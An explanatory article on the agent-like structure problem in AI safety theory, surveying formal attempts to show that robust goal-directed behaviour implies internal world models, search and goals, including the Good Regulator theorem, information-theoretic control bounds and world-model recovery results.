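# Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like internal structure?

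## The question and the attempts to state it precisely

The agent-like structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents mathematically. The question is whether a system that reliably brings about particular outcomes must internally model its surroundings, search for plans and represent its goal, or whether it can succeed without doing any of these.

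A robot can always get out of a maze that has no loops by keeping its left side against the wall and rolling forward. It needs no map, plan, or internal representation of the exit. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives this wall-following rule as an example of success without agent-like internal structure. Someone who saw only the robot's results over a thousand different mazes might conclude that it knew the way.

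In this research, a policy is any rule or program that turns a history of observations into actions, whether or not it is an agent internally. A policy shows agent-like behavior when it reliably steers its environment into a small set of outcomes from many starting conditions. It has agent-like structure when it contains a world model (internal information that can be used to predict the effects of actions), a search process that finds plans, and a represented goal. In loop-free mazes, the wall-follower shows agent-like behavior without agent-like structure. In a maze with loops, it may circle the same block of walls forever, which suggests that the range of environments matters a great deal.

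The question matters in practice because there are AI systems whose internal workings nobody can read well. Many arguments about dangerous AI start from a model with a particular kind of internal structure, and Altair wants to replace informal reasoning about how common such models are with formal counting. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, if behavior implies structure, test results alone put a bound on how agentic a system is. If it does not, systems can perform well across many environments without being agents, and the group expects those systems to be less dangerous.

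### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, posted the question on the LessWrong forum in August 2019 and conceded that it was not well specified. He first suggested that an agent-like architecture has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Most of those terms still needed defining. A world model might be anything that has high mutual information with the environment, meaning that knowing one gives a lot of information about the other. He thought there might be no definition of search broad enough to cover everything that deserves the name. He told readers to do whatever made "agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture" a true theorem.

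That freedom has a limit, because defining agent-like behavior as the behavior that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the theorem true but worthless. Garrabrant wanted a class of architectures that one can pick out both by what the systems do and by how they are written. He leaned towards thinking that nobody could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original question, but he thought the attempt was worth making because it might show what the terms ought to mean.

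He also saw that the agent-like architecture may lie outside the program. A lookup table, which only stores an action for every possible observation history, can copy any agent's behavior over a finite stretch of time, but perhaps only an agent-like process could have filled in the table. So his longer conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to one's attention. He needs the last option because a short program can print every possible lookup table, including brilliant ones, without any intelligence having gone into it. The hard part is then finding a brilliant table among all the others.

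### Selection theorems

John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, made the question part of a larger research program. A selection theorem is a result about what kind of system survives when natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition selects for performance in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted such theorems to identify the high-level components of agents, how those components connect to each other and to the world, and how this abstract picture maps onto the underlying neurons or circuits. One of his starting points was the observation that animals that stay in one place usually do not develop brains, and he asked whether someone could turn that into a general theorem.

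The best-known examples available to him were the coherence theorems, which establish that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. "Equivalent" here means only that the strategy's choices match those of a utility maximizer. The theorems don't show whether it contains a utility function. Similarly, two sorting programs can return identical lists even if one splits the list recursively and the other moves items into place one at a time, so a theorem about their outputs cannot distinguish them.

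### The 2022 statement

Thomas Kwa then wrote down what a full answer would look like, and Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, adopted his wording and explained what would count as a solution. The premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, and that the probability of this approaches 1 as model size, optimization power or some similar quantity grows. Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the claim precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof also qualified if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker claim. The bounty would fall to zero over roughly a year.

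Kwa's version of the premise left out robustness, as Thane Ruthenis pointed out in the comments. His example was a thermostat. An ordinary one holds a room at a set temperature, but the interesting one could do so even while a hostile civilization tried to cool the room. Wentworth had meant this all along, and added the word "robustly".

Much of Wentworth's post explains what "has a search process" means. In his sense, a search process is a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. It can use any method, and need not list every action and score each one, which he calls brute-force search. This is a claim about structure because nothing of consequence passes between the subsystem and the rest of the system except the goal and the plan. In statistical terms, the goal and plan together form a Markov blanket, a set of variables such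 that, once one knows their values, what happens inside the blanket gives no further information about what happens outside it. Wentworth allows for noise. A cosmic ray may flip something in a brain's world model, but a random flip carries no signal from outside, so the blanket still holds.

The world model should be a subsystem of the same sort, though he is less sure of its interface. It takes in observations, and the search process can query it. The goal probably refers to things the model represents, which is how goals enter a statement that otherwise mentions only a model and a search. Alex Flint objected that a planner can reach the same plans with its modeling and planning thoroughly mixed together, so even this much modularity is an assumption about which systems selection favors.

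Wentworth set the bar for solutions high, in several respects:

- Behavioral equivalence earns nothing. That excludes the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem, an older result linking good control to modeling.
- The framework has to be able to represent something like the everyday world. An environment with no hidden state is too simple, and so is one with too few states.
- It must also cover neural networks and organisms in principle, without blowing up exponentially.
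- A proof may use any framework that plausibly fits the real world. A disproof has to defeat all of them.

The asymmetry between proof and disproof exists because someone can always pick an absurdly general environment and show that nothing holds in it, much as one can "prove" learning impossible by demanding that a learner cope with every conceivable function. Real environments are less general, since they have finite signal speeds and regular laws. Wentworth's model of a good disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one system of arithmetic but which carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

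He expected many people to cite Rice's theorem instead. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It would conflict with Garrabrant's hope if agent-like architecture could be recognized by reading code and coincided exactly with agent-like behavior, because reading code would then decide a behavioral property. Wentworth's answer is that neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. Garrabrant had hoped that a probabilistic claim about a program's whole causal history might also avoid the problem. In addition, the 2022 statement runs only from behavior to structure, so it doesn't require the exact match on which the objection depends. A program can have agent-like structure and still achieve little. Flint remarked that a very general modeling-and-planning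 program on an ordinary computer, wired up to sensors and motors, would be too slow to achieve much.

### Altair's formalism

In early 2024, at the part-time research program AI Safety Camp, Altair led a team of six that worked on expressing this description mathematically. In the resulting setup, the environment emits a one-bit observation at each time step, the policy updates its memory and outputs a one-bit action, and the environment changes state in response. The policy receives only the observation, not the whole state, so the setup includes the hidden state that Wentworth asked for.

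He then builds up the claim in stages.

1. Fix a class of environments, ENV. It has to be diverse, or something like the wall-follower will do perfectly.
2. Fix a class of policies, POL, described in a way that gives each one an internal structure as well as a behavior.
3. Run every policy in every environment for t steps and give each an overall score, perf(π, t). Keep only the policies that score at least r.
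4. Discard every policy whose description length, the number of bits needed to write it down as a program, exceeds n. This removes the lookup tables. The limit n must still leave room for at least one genuine agent, or the filter might leave nothing that performs well.
5. Replace the threshold r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance. In t steps there are only 2^t possible action sequences, so only finitely many scores are possible, and a threshold that rose forever would eventually eliminate everybody.
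6. Give each policy a degree of agent structure, struct(π), from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

The hoped-for result is a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε shrinking to zero as the run gets longer and the performance closer to ideal. (Altair's formula sends δ to infinity along with t. Since δ measures a shortfall, the sensible reading is that it goes to zero.) Given a model's size, the length of its run and its score, one could then read off the minimum amount of agent structure it must have.

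For a fixed n there are only finitely many programs, so the hope reduces to the claim that every short policy with less than full agent structure must eventually stay at least some fixed distance below ideal performance. This claim is false if ENV contains only loop-free mazes and the score is whether the policy ever gets out, because the wall-follower is short and performs perfectly without full agent structure. The question is whether the claim holds for some richer class of environments. Altair allows that it may not, and that a whole family of policies may have perfect long-run performance and no agent structure.

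Altair doesn't call any of this a conjecture, because a conjecture has a truth value and he has given most of the objects only type signatures, which specify the kinds of input and output. He leaves perf unspecified apart from suggesting expected utility, the ideal agent is a placeholder, and struct is a function from policies to numbers that nobody knows how to compute. The gap at struct seems the most serious, because a bad choice would lead back to Garrabrant's trap, a theorem that is true by definition. Altair also lists some easier targets, such as showing that policies that do better than average have at least some agent structure, and one discouraging possibility, that agent structure is formally undecidable.

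### Getting rid of lookup tables

Every version of the claim has to account for the lookup table, which can be very large even for a short lifetime. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, as reproduced in Alex's Notes, the number of rows is the total number of possible observation histories of each length: |P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T, where |P| is the number of possible observations and T is the lifetime in steps. With 10 observations and 20 steps, the table has about 1.1 × 10^20 rows. At one bit per stored action, it would fill about 14 exabytes, and a twenty-first step would multiply its size by ten. A table for chess needs 10^150 entries, while the known universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms.

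Excluding tables by length is therefore easy in principle, and Alfred Harwood (2025) calculates how many correct answers it takes in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A table that answers m test inputs correctly must store 2m entries, one for each input and one for each output. It can be compressed by giving common values short code words and rare values long ones, but the codes must remain decodable, which limits how short they can be. The best code word for a value that makes up a fraction p of the entries has length log₂(1/p). When all the inputs and outputs are different, the table takes at least 2m × log₂(2m) bits. In that case, 502 correct answers are enough to show that a 10,000-bit program is not a lookup table.

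This bound is safe but slightly odd. Harwood's example has a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs, each a billion bits long, so writing them all out takes 200 billion bits. The compressed floor is only about 1,530 bits, because it leaves out the program that expands the code words. A commenter objected that this allows arbitrary decoding machinery in something still called a table. Harwood replied that a compressed table keeps the important feature, which is that one can point to a row and say which input and output it stands for. He accepted that hybrids exist, such as a program that reduces a number modulo 10 and then consults a ten-row table, but thought that such a program has at least captured something real about the function. A program under the bound may still compute the wrong function, if that function happens to agree with the right one on the tests. Harwood fairly calls his result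 a "very weak" selection theorem.

Another way to rule out lookup tables is to require robustness. Altair observes that for any finite table there may be a larger class of environments for which it has no rows. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, turns this into a proof for policies that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The environment grows without end, adding new starting states and goals, and a policy is more robust the faster its total success grows. A table covers finitely many cases and takes a default action in the rest, so in the long run it does no better than a policy that always takes the default. Any policy more robust than every constant policy must therefore take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each. A finite automaton can do this only by looping through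 its states, and the proof shows that it has at least two distinct loops.

The post describes this as a long way from an agent. For example, a machine that takes one action after a 0 and another after a 1 already has two loops, but it models nothing. Still, in this case good behavior over a wide enough range requires a feature of the internal structure, which is the kind of result everyone working on this question wants.

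Garrabrant's appeal to causal history doesn't exclude lookup tables, but places the agent in the process that produced the table, since something had to get 10^20 rows right. That is plausible, but it gives up the part of the conclusion that an engineer would want, because knowing that an agent was involved in producing the table does not help predict what the table will do next. Limiting the program's length looks like the most useful way to exclude tables in practice. Harwood notes that the possible inputs to a language model far outnumber what the model could store, which rules out a pure table. However, a length limit cannot distinguish agents from the other short programs that remain.

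### A virus, an exploit and evolution

When Flint asked whether a single physical counterexample would refute the 2022 statement, Wentworth said that it could in principle, but that he would first suspect that the problem description was missing a condition. Flint offered several counterexamples. A virus released into a large population steers everyone toward coughing without planning anything. A computer running an automated exploit for an unknown flaw in Linux waits a day and then takes over machines across the internet, without a model or a planning routine. Natural selection spreads a species over new territory and changes the environments the species reaches.

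Adam Jermyn replied that the pathogen and the exploit are not robust. Immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines, and software vendors patch the flaw that the exploit uses. A system that could model and plan would then look for another way in, whereas the script would just stop working. This seems right for both cases as Flint described them, and it also shows how much the claim depends on the added word "robustly".

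Eigil Rischel had another answer to the exploit. He argued that almost no initial state of a computer contains a working attack, so one has to count the programmer, who certainly has a world model. Flint replied that almost no initial state of a lump of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen contains a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a human being. If the exploit's improbability is a reason to look for what produced it, there is no obvious reason to stop at the programmer. This objection defeats Rischel's answer, unless there is some principle about where to stop, but leaves Jermyn's intact.

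A pathogen that evolves gets around the vaccine, but it then becomes a case of natural selection, which nobody resolved and which Jermyn said confused him the most. DNA adapted to its surroundings is a sort of world model, and selection is a sort of planning process, though a very short-sighted one. In the 2019 discussion, Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, but he suspected a spectrum on which evolution alone gets no further than insects with fixed routines. Broadening the terms "world model" and "planning" to cover evolution would, however, weaken the theorem.

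Flint's follow-up is the most instructive part of the exchange. He describes a computer that sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. It is hard to say where its world model is. A faster version trains a predictor on video from the robots and searches for designs predicted to do well. This version clearly has a world model and a search process, but they were added to speed up a system that had neither in any clear form. Flint suspected that this clean layout is only one way to organize information for action, the one human engineers happened to settle on. If he is right, a true theorem would probably need to limit time or computation as well as program length, because slow, blind selection also finds good designs eventually.

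### Formal status in 2026

Nobody has published a proof or a disproof of the general claim, and there is still no agreed statement to prove. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". LessWrong's index page *Agent-Structure Problem*, last revised in March 2026, lists eight entries, including Garrabrant's question, Wentworth's 2022 statement and Altair's formalism, but no resolution. The newest entry, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, informally describes how language models work, and readers disputed both the description and its implications. One pointed out that enough shallow circuits, combined, can implement nearly any program.

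The strongest recent theorems cover only part of agent-like structure. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that a policy must carry predictive information and memory if its average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable success, is low on suitable families of prediction tasks. The proofs do not show that the policy must search or represent goals, and they cover only the distinctions that the tasks test.

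## How much a successful controller must know about its environment

Any policy that contains a world model must also contain information about the world. The claim that success requires such information is therefore weaker than the claim that it requires a world model, and it has the longest history of any part of the argument. Since 1970, people have cited a theorem whose title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", seems to make the stronger claim that a full model is required.

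### What the Good Regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that making a model is necessary for regulation, not just optional. If so, an engineer designing airport traffic control could safely begin by building a model, and brain researchers would know that the brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

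Their setup has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. For a thermostat, S might be the outside temperature, R the heating or cooling, and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

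H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)).

Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 5 bits when 32 outcomes are equally likely.

To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcome distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. It may still choose randomly between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby treat this as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, the action is a fixed function of the state, R = h(S), which is all they mean by a model.

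The Good Regulator Theorem shows far less than its title suggests, because it counts any deterministic function of the system's state as a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) points out that this function can be constant. If one action gives the same outcome whatever the system does, a regulator that always takes that action reduces the outcome's entropy to zero, and so counts as a model of a system it ignores. Harwood suggests reading the theorem as a result about entropy rather than about models, and repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which is perfect regulation when judged by entropy alone. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) notes that a regulator that merely copies the state to its output also qualifies, however complicated the system is. It doesn't have to infer the state, because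 the proof assumes that it observes the state perfectly.

The word "every" in the title is also wrong, since the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that does cover every good regulator, but with a weaker definition of "model". They count a regulator as good if there is some set of acceptable joint states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that accompany it in that set and treat the list as the regulator's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

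So one can interpret every good regulator as having a model, but one can interpret a doorstop that way too. A doorstop has one internal state and therefore one belief, which never changes, while a detective's beliefs change with the evidence. The theorem holds for both, so it doesn't establish how much a given system's beliefs respond to evidence. Virgo and colleagues leave that question mostly to future work.

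Control theory has a related result, the Internal Model Principle of Francis and Wonham (1976). Roughly, a feedback controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances, even when the controlled system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. This result does concern internal structure, but it holds only under strong assumptions.

### Remembering before the task is known

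Wentworth keeps a more demanding notion of a model and looks for conditions that would force a regulator to have one. He first drops the assumption of perfect observation, so the regulator receives evidence X, which may reveal S only partly, and chooses actions to maximize expected utility. The posterior is the probability distribution over S given X. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, and the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way. Its action therefore depends on X only through the posterior. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for a regulator that minimizes entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version for that case.

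So far this is only behavioral equivalence, meaning that the regulator acts as if it had computed a posterior but may not have. Wentworth later refused to accept such equivalence as an answer to the agent-like structure problem.

His main change is to make the information arrive in two rounds. For example, a courier reads the morning's traffic reports (X), has to throw them away, and only then learns the delivery address (Y). The state of the roads is S, and what the courier remembers of the reports is M. The address determines which problem the courier has to solve, so M has to be useful for any address that might come up.

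If two sets of reports give different posteriors for the roads, and for at least one address this changes the best route, then the memory must differ between them. Otherwise the courier will sometimes take the wrong route. If two sets of reports give the same posterior, the best route is the same for every address, and a memory that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. Together these give

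M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′).

The memory corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, so a constant memory is no longer enough unless the evidence never changes the posterior. The theorem also improves on the 1970 version by describing something inside the regulator rather than just its behavior.

It depends on four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it acts.
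- Storage is costly, so the memory holds the minimum that optimal decisions allow.
- For any two different posteriors, some later message poses a task on which the best actions differ.

The last condition matters most, because without it a controller may need to remember very little. A courier with only one customer, for example, needs to remember only which route to take, which may be a single bit. The theorem is attractive for machine learning because one could take X as a neural network's training data, M as its weights and Y as a later input. But trained networks are neither optimal nor minimal, and Wentworth's proof does not cover a memory that is nearly optimal or holds slightly more information than it needs.

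Even when all four conditions hold, the memory could be an arbitrary serial number for the posterior, meaningless without the part of the regulator that decodes it. The proof also doesn't restrict how the regulator chooses an action from M and Y. The regulator could use a lookup table with a row for every pair, so the theorem gives no evidence of search. It also gives no evidence of a represented goal, because the utility function is part of the analyst's definition of "optimal" and the regulator need not contain a copy.

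### The price of control in bits

Optimality is a lot to ask of a real system. A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 does without it, and relates the amount of control a policy achieves to the amount of information it uses. Earplugs quieten a room without any information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse, and what they achieve beyond the earplugs depends on that measurement. The theorem puts a limit on the extra:

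ΔH ≤ ΔH_MaxBlind + I(X;A).

Here X is the state of the environment before the policy acts, A is the action, and Y now stands for the state afterwards. The other symbols are:

- ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), the entropy reduction that the policy achieves.
- I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A), the mutual information between state and action. H(X|A) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once one knows the action.
- ΔH_MaxBlind, the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution of X. A blind policy is one whose action is independent of the state. The dynamics, meaning the rule by which X and A produce Y, stay the same throughout.

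For example, in one guessing game, a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy.

A player with no information can do no better than enter a fixed string such as 11111. This occasionally turns 11111 into 00000, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. If the player sees the first two bits, copies them and fills in the rest with ones, four strings can match instead of one. Someone who sees this player enter 10111 can tell that the computer's string began with 10. The entropy of X given the action is therefore 3 bits rather than 5, so the action and X share 2 bits of mutual information.

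| Bits the player sees | Output entropy H(Y) | Reduction ΔH | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is lower than one might expect because ΔH_MaxBlind is 1 bit in this game, not the 0.06 bits in the first row. Suppose the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability. A player who always enters 11111 gets 00000 every time, and so removes 1 bit of entropy without looking at anything. *Proof Explained*, a December 2025 post on the theorem, shows that no other starting distribution lets a blind player remove more entropy.

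The proof makes it clear why the maximum has to run over every starting distribution. Take only the occasions on which an informed player enters 10111. On those occasions the player does exactly what a blind player who always enters 10111 would do, but the computer's strings follow a different distribution, the one that led this player to choose 10111. Since that distribution could be almost anything, the blind baseline must cover all of them. For each action, then, the entropy falls by at most ΔH_MaxBlind, and averaging over actions gives

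H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_MaxBlind.

Knowing the action cannot raise the average entropy of Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A) and can replace it in the inequality. Adding the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides then gives the theorem.

The guarantee can be loose. A player who sees four bits uses 4 bits of information, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17. A tester can raise the guarantee by choosing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the guarantee rises to 3. *Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Blind players can't reduce entropy at all there, and the same test guarantees the full 4 bits. This fits the idea that demanding environments reveal more about a policy than easy ones.

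Sometimes the baseline is too high for the theorem to be useful. Suppose it rains half the time, and a policy succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. A policy that always succeeds makes the outcome certain despite one bit of uncertainty about the weather. But a policy that always stays at home also makes the outcome certain, because it always fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the successful policy.

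Replacing entropy with expected utility does not help directly. Some combination of starting state and action gives the largest possible gain in utility. A blind policy that always takes that action gets this gain if the environment always starts in that state, so no informed policy can beat the baseline.

A 2026 generalization does better by measuring how far a policy's outcomes are from a chosen goal distribution, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses the gap between two distributions in bits. The baseline is the best policy that acts in the same environment without information about it. If a policy hits the goal distribution exactly, its action must share at least as many bits with the environment as the baseline's divergence from the goal. The bound needs a correction term for imperfect policies. In the umbrella case, an uninformed policy that has to be ready for both kinds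 of weather can only toss a coin, which leaves it 1 bit from the goal distribution. A policy that always goes out properly equipped must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. This measure seems closer to what the agent-like structure problem needs, because a policy scores well by reaching a goal rather than by making the outcome predictable.

### What an optimal policy reveals about the dynamics

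The player in the guessing game knows the rules, and only the string is unknown. A world model must also include the rules, meaning how the environment responds to actions, but the Touchette-Lloyd theorem does not measure knowledge of those rules. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the policy always observes the exact state but the dynamics are unknown.

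The environment has n states and m actions. For each state and action, it has a list of n probabilities for the next state. Each list sums to 1, so n − 1 of its probabilities are free, and the whole environment has nm(n − 1) free parameters. A deterministic policy without memory assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ such policies. If an observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments, then learning that a particular policy is optimal for a given reward provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

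The proof divides the space of possible environments by which policy is optimal in each. Ties occur only in a set of environments with zero volume, so they don't affect the calculation. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the space. If policy A is optimal in one environment, we can make another where policy B is optimal by swapping the consequences of their two actions in each state where they choose differently. B then moves through the states exactly as A did before. The swap preserves volume, so A and B are optimal in equally large regions. The space therefore divides into mⁿ equal parts, and learning which policy is optimal identifies one of them, which gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

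With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies, and the optimal one carries about 46 bits of information about the environment. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, so the policy carries roughly one-fortieth of a bit per parameter. Each parameter is a real number, which would generally take infinitely many bits to specify exactly.

The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in all states. It covers discounted rewards, long-run averages and totals over a finite time, apart from a special case with only one step. It also holds if the uniform distribution is replaced by any other that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. The policy must be exactly optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies, memory and partial observability to future work. Their result requires success at only one goal,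 while a theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers much more about the environment but requires policies that succeed at many goals.

### The same bits in different forms

Writing down one of 5 actions for each of 20 states also takes 46 bits, so a table with 20 entries holds all the information the theorem requires. A policy that takes action 3 in every state also holds this information in the rare environments where it is optimal. The observer gains 46 bits by learning that this policy is optimal, even though its action never depends on the state. These bits measure how much the policy's optimality rules out, and the policy need not store them as facts about the world or use them when it acts. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about the form of any internal model.

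Mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding, so it does not depend on the form the information takes. A road map and an encrypted copy of it have the same mutual information with the roads, but only someone with the key can use the copy to plan a journey. In the guessing game, a player uses 5 bits whether they copy all five bits, look up each string in a 32-row table, or flip every bit before entering the string. The player who flips every bit never matches and removes no entropy.

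All three players have a world model by Garrabrant's suggested standard of high mutual information, but high mutual information is not enough to predict the effects of actions. The optimal policy in the 20-state environment gives the best action in each state, but not where that action or the other four would lead.

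## When a world model can be recovered from behavior

A policy that pursues only one goal reveals little about the actions it never takes. But if a policy can pursue many goals, a tester can have it choose between possibilities and learn from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough of these choices reveal how the whole environment responds to actions, to within a known margin of error.

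Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The policy has access to the exact state at every step, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. For each state s, action a and next state s′, taking a in s leads to s′ with a fixed transition probability P. They define a world model as any set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded errors. This standard is stricter than high mutual information, because accurate estimates are enough to simulate the environment and plan in it.

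The policy receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Some goals depend partly on luck, so Richens and colleagues compare the policy with the best possible one. A policy has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy deals with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a policy with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. So δ limits the policy's regret, measured as a fraction of the best achievable chance.

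For any n greater than 1, the policy's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 1,000. Even a poor policy is enough to estimate P accurately if its goals are long enough. At δ = 0.9, the policy only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, but goals of depth 10,500 still give P to within 0.02.

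The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is larger than P. A policy can therefore meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand transition as impossible, which is a problem if that transition is dangerous.

### A bet on a sticky door

The proof requires the policy to commit in advance to one of two possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then shuts again. A tester who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed. It can beep and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can flash a light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. After the signal, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so its choice of signal shows which outcome the policy favors.

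| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | more than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

As the tester raises k, the best policy switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. An optimal policy switches there only if P is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pushes would narrow that range. An imperfect policy can switch at the wrong k only if the two bets are close enough there for its failure rate δ to allow the worse one. Here, any policy with δ below 0.38 must switch at k = 3.

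Each push adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the opening signal adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21, and n = 100 in the formula corresponds to about 50 pushes. The tester repeats the procedure for every transition but only has to observe the robot's opening signals, not the pushes, so all the information comes from the policy.

The proof uses only these bets, roughly one for each value of k per transition, so the policy doesn't need to be good at every goal of depth n. A policy that handles this small set of simple tasks therefore carries enough information for someone to plan for any other task in the same environment.

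Richens and Everitt (2024) had already used the idea of looking for a switch in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where they keep the goal fixed and change the environment. For example, a program might diagnose a disease partly from fever. If many patients start taking a drug that lowers fever, the program has to adjust, and the right adjustment depends on whether the disease causes the fever or the fever causes the disease. Richens and Everitt prove that policies with low regret under a large enough range of such changes determine an approximate causal model, which describes what influences what and how strongly. For optimal policies the model is exact, except in a few finely tuned environments.

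The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as prediction, so it is less relevant to systems that change their environment. But adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables tend to change together, transition probabilities generally don't show which one influences the other.

### Short-sighted policies

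The 2025 theorem guarantees nothing at n = 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that a policy needs no world model if it only has goals it must achieve at the very next step. It only has to pick the action most likely to work. If an optimal policy pushes a door when it could have pulled, pushing is at least as likely to open it, but both might work 1% of the time or 99%. No procedure can bound any transition probability from these choices, even though the policy is optimal. A ranking of actions is still information about the environment, of the kind that Harwood and colleagues measured.

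Neither result covers policies with a single distant goal, such as eventually getting out of a maze. The main theorem doesn't apply because this goal has a depth of 1, and the result on short-sighted policies doesn't apply because the goal isn't immediate. The wall-following robot is therefore not a counterexample to either result. The main theorem depends on the policy's ability to respond to many different goals, which a wall-follower lacks.

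### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between bets. These bets were simpler than the one on the door, since the agent only chose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures.

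Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, with the average error falling roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

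However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model without access to the agent's internals, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. Longer goals also eventually stopped reducing the error. For the least trained agents, it was still 0.155 at depth 600, presumably because the procedure had by then recovered the agents' own model, including its mistakes.

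### Random choices and hidden states
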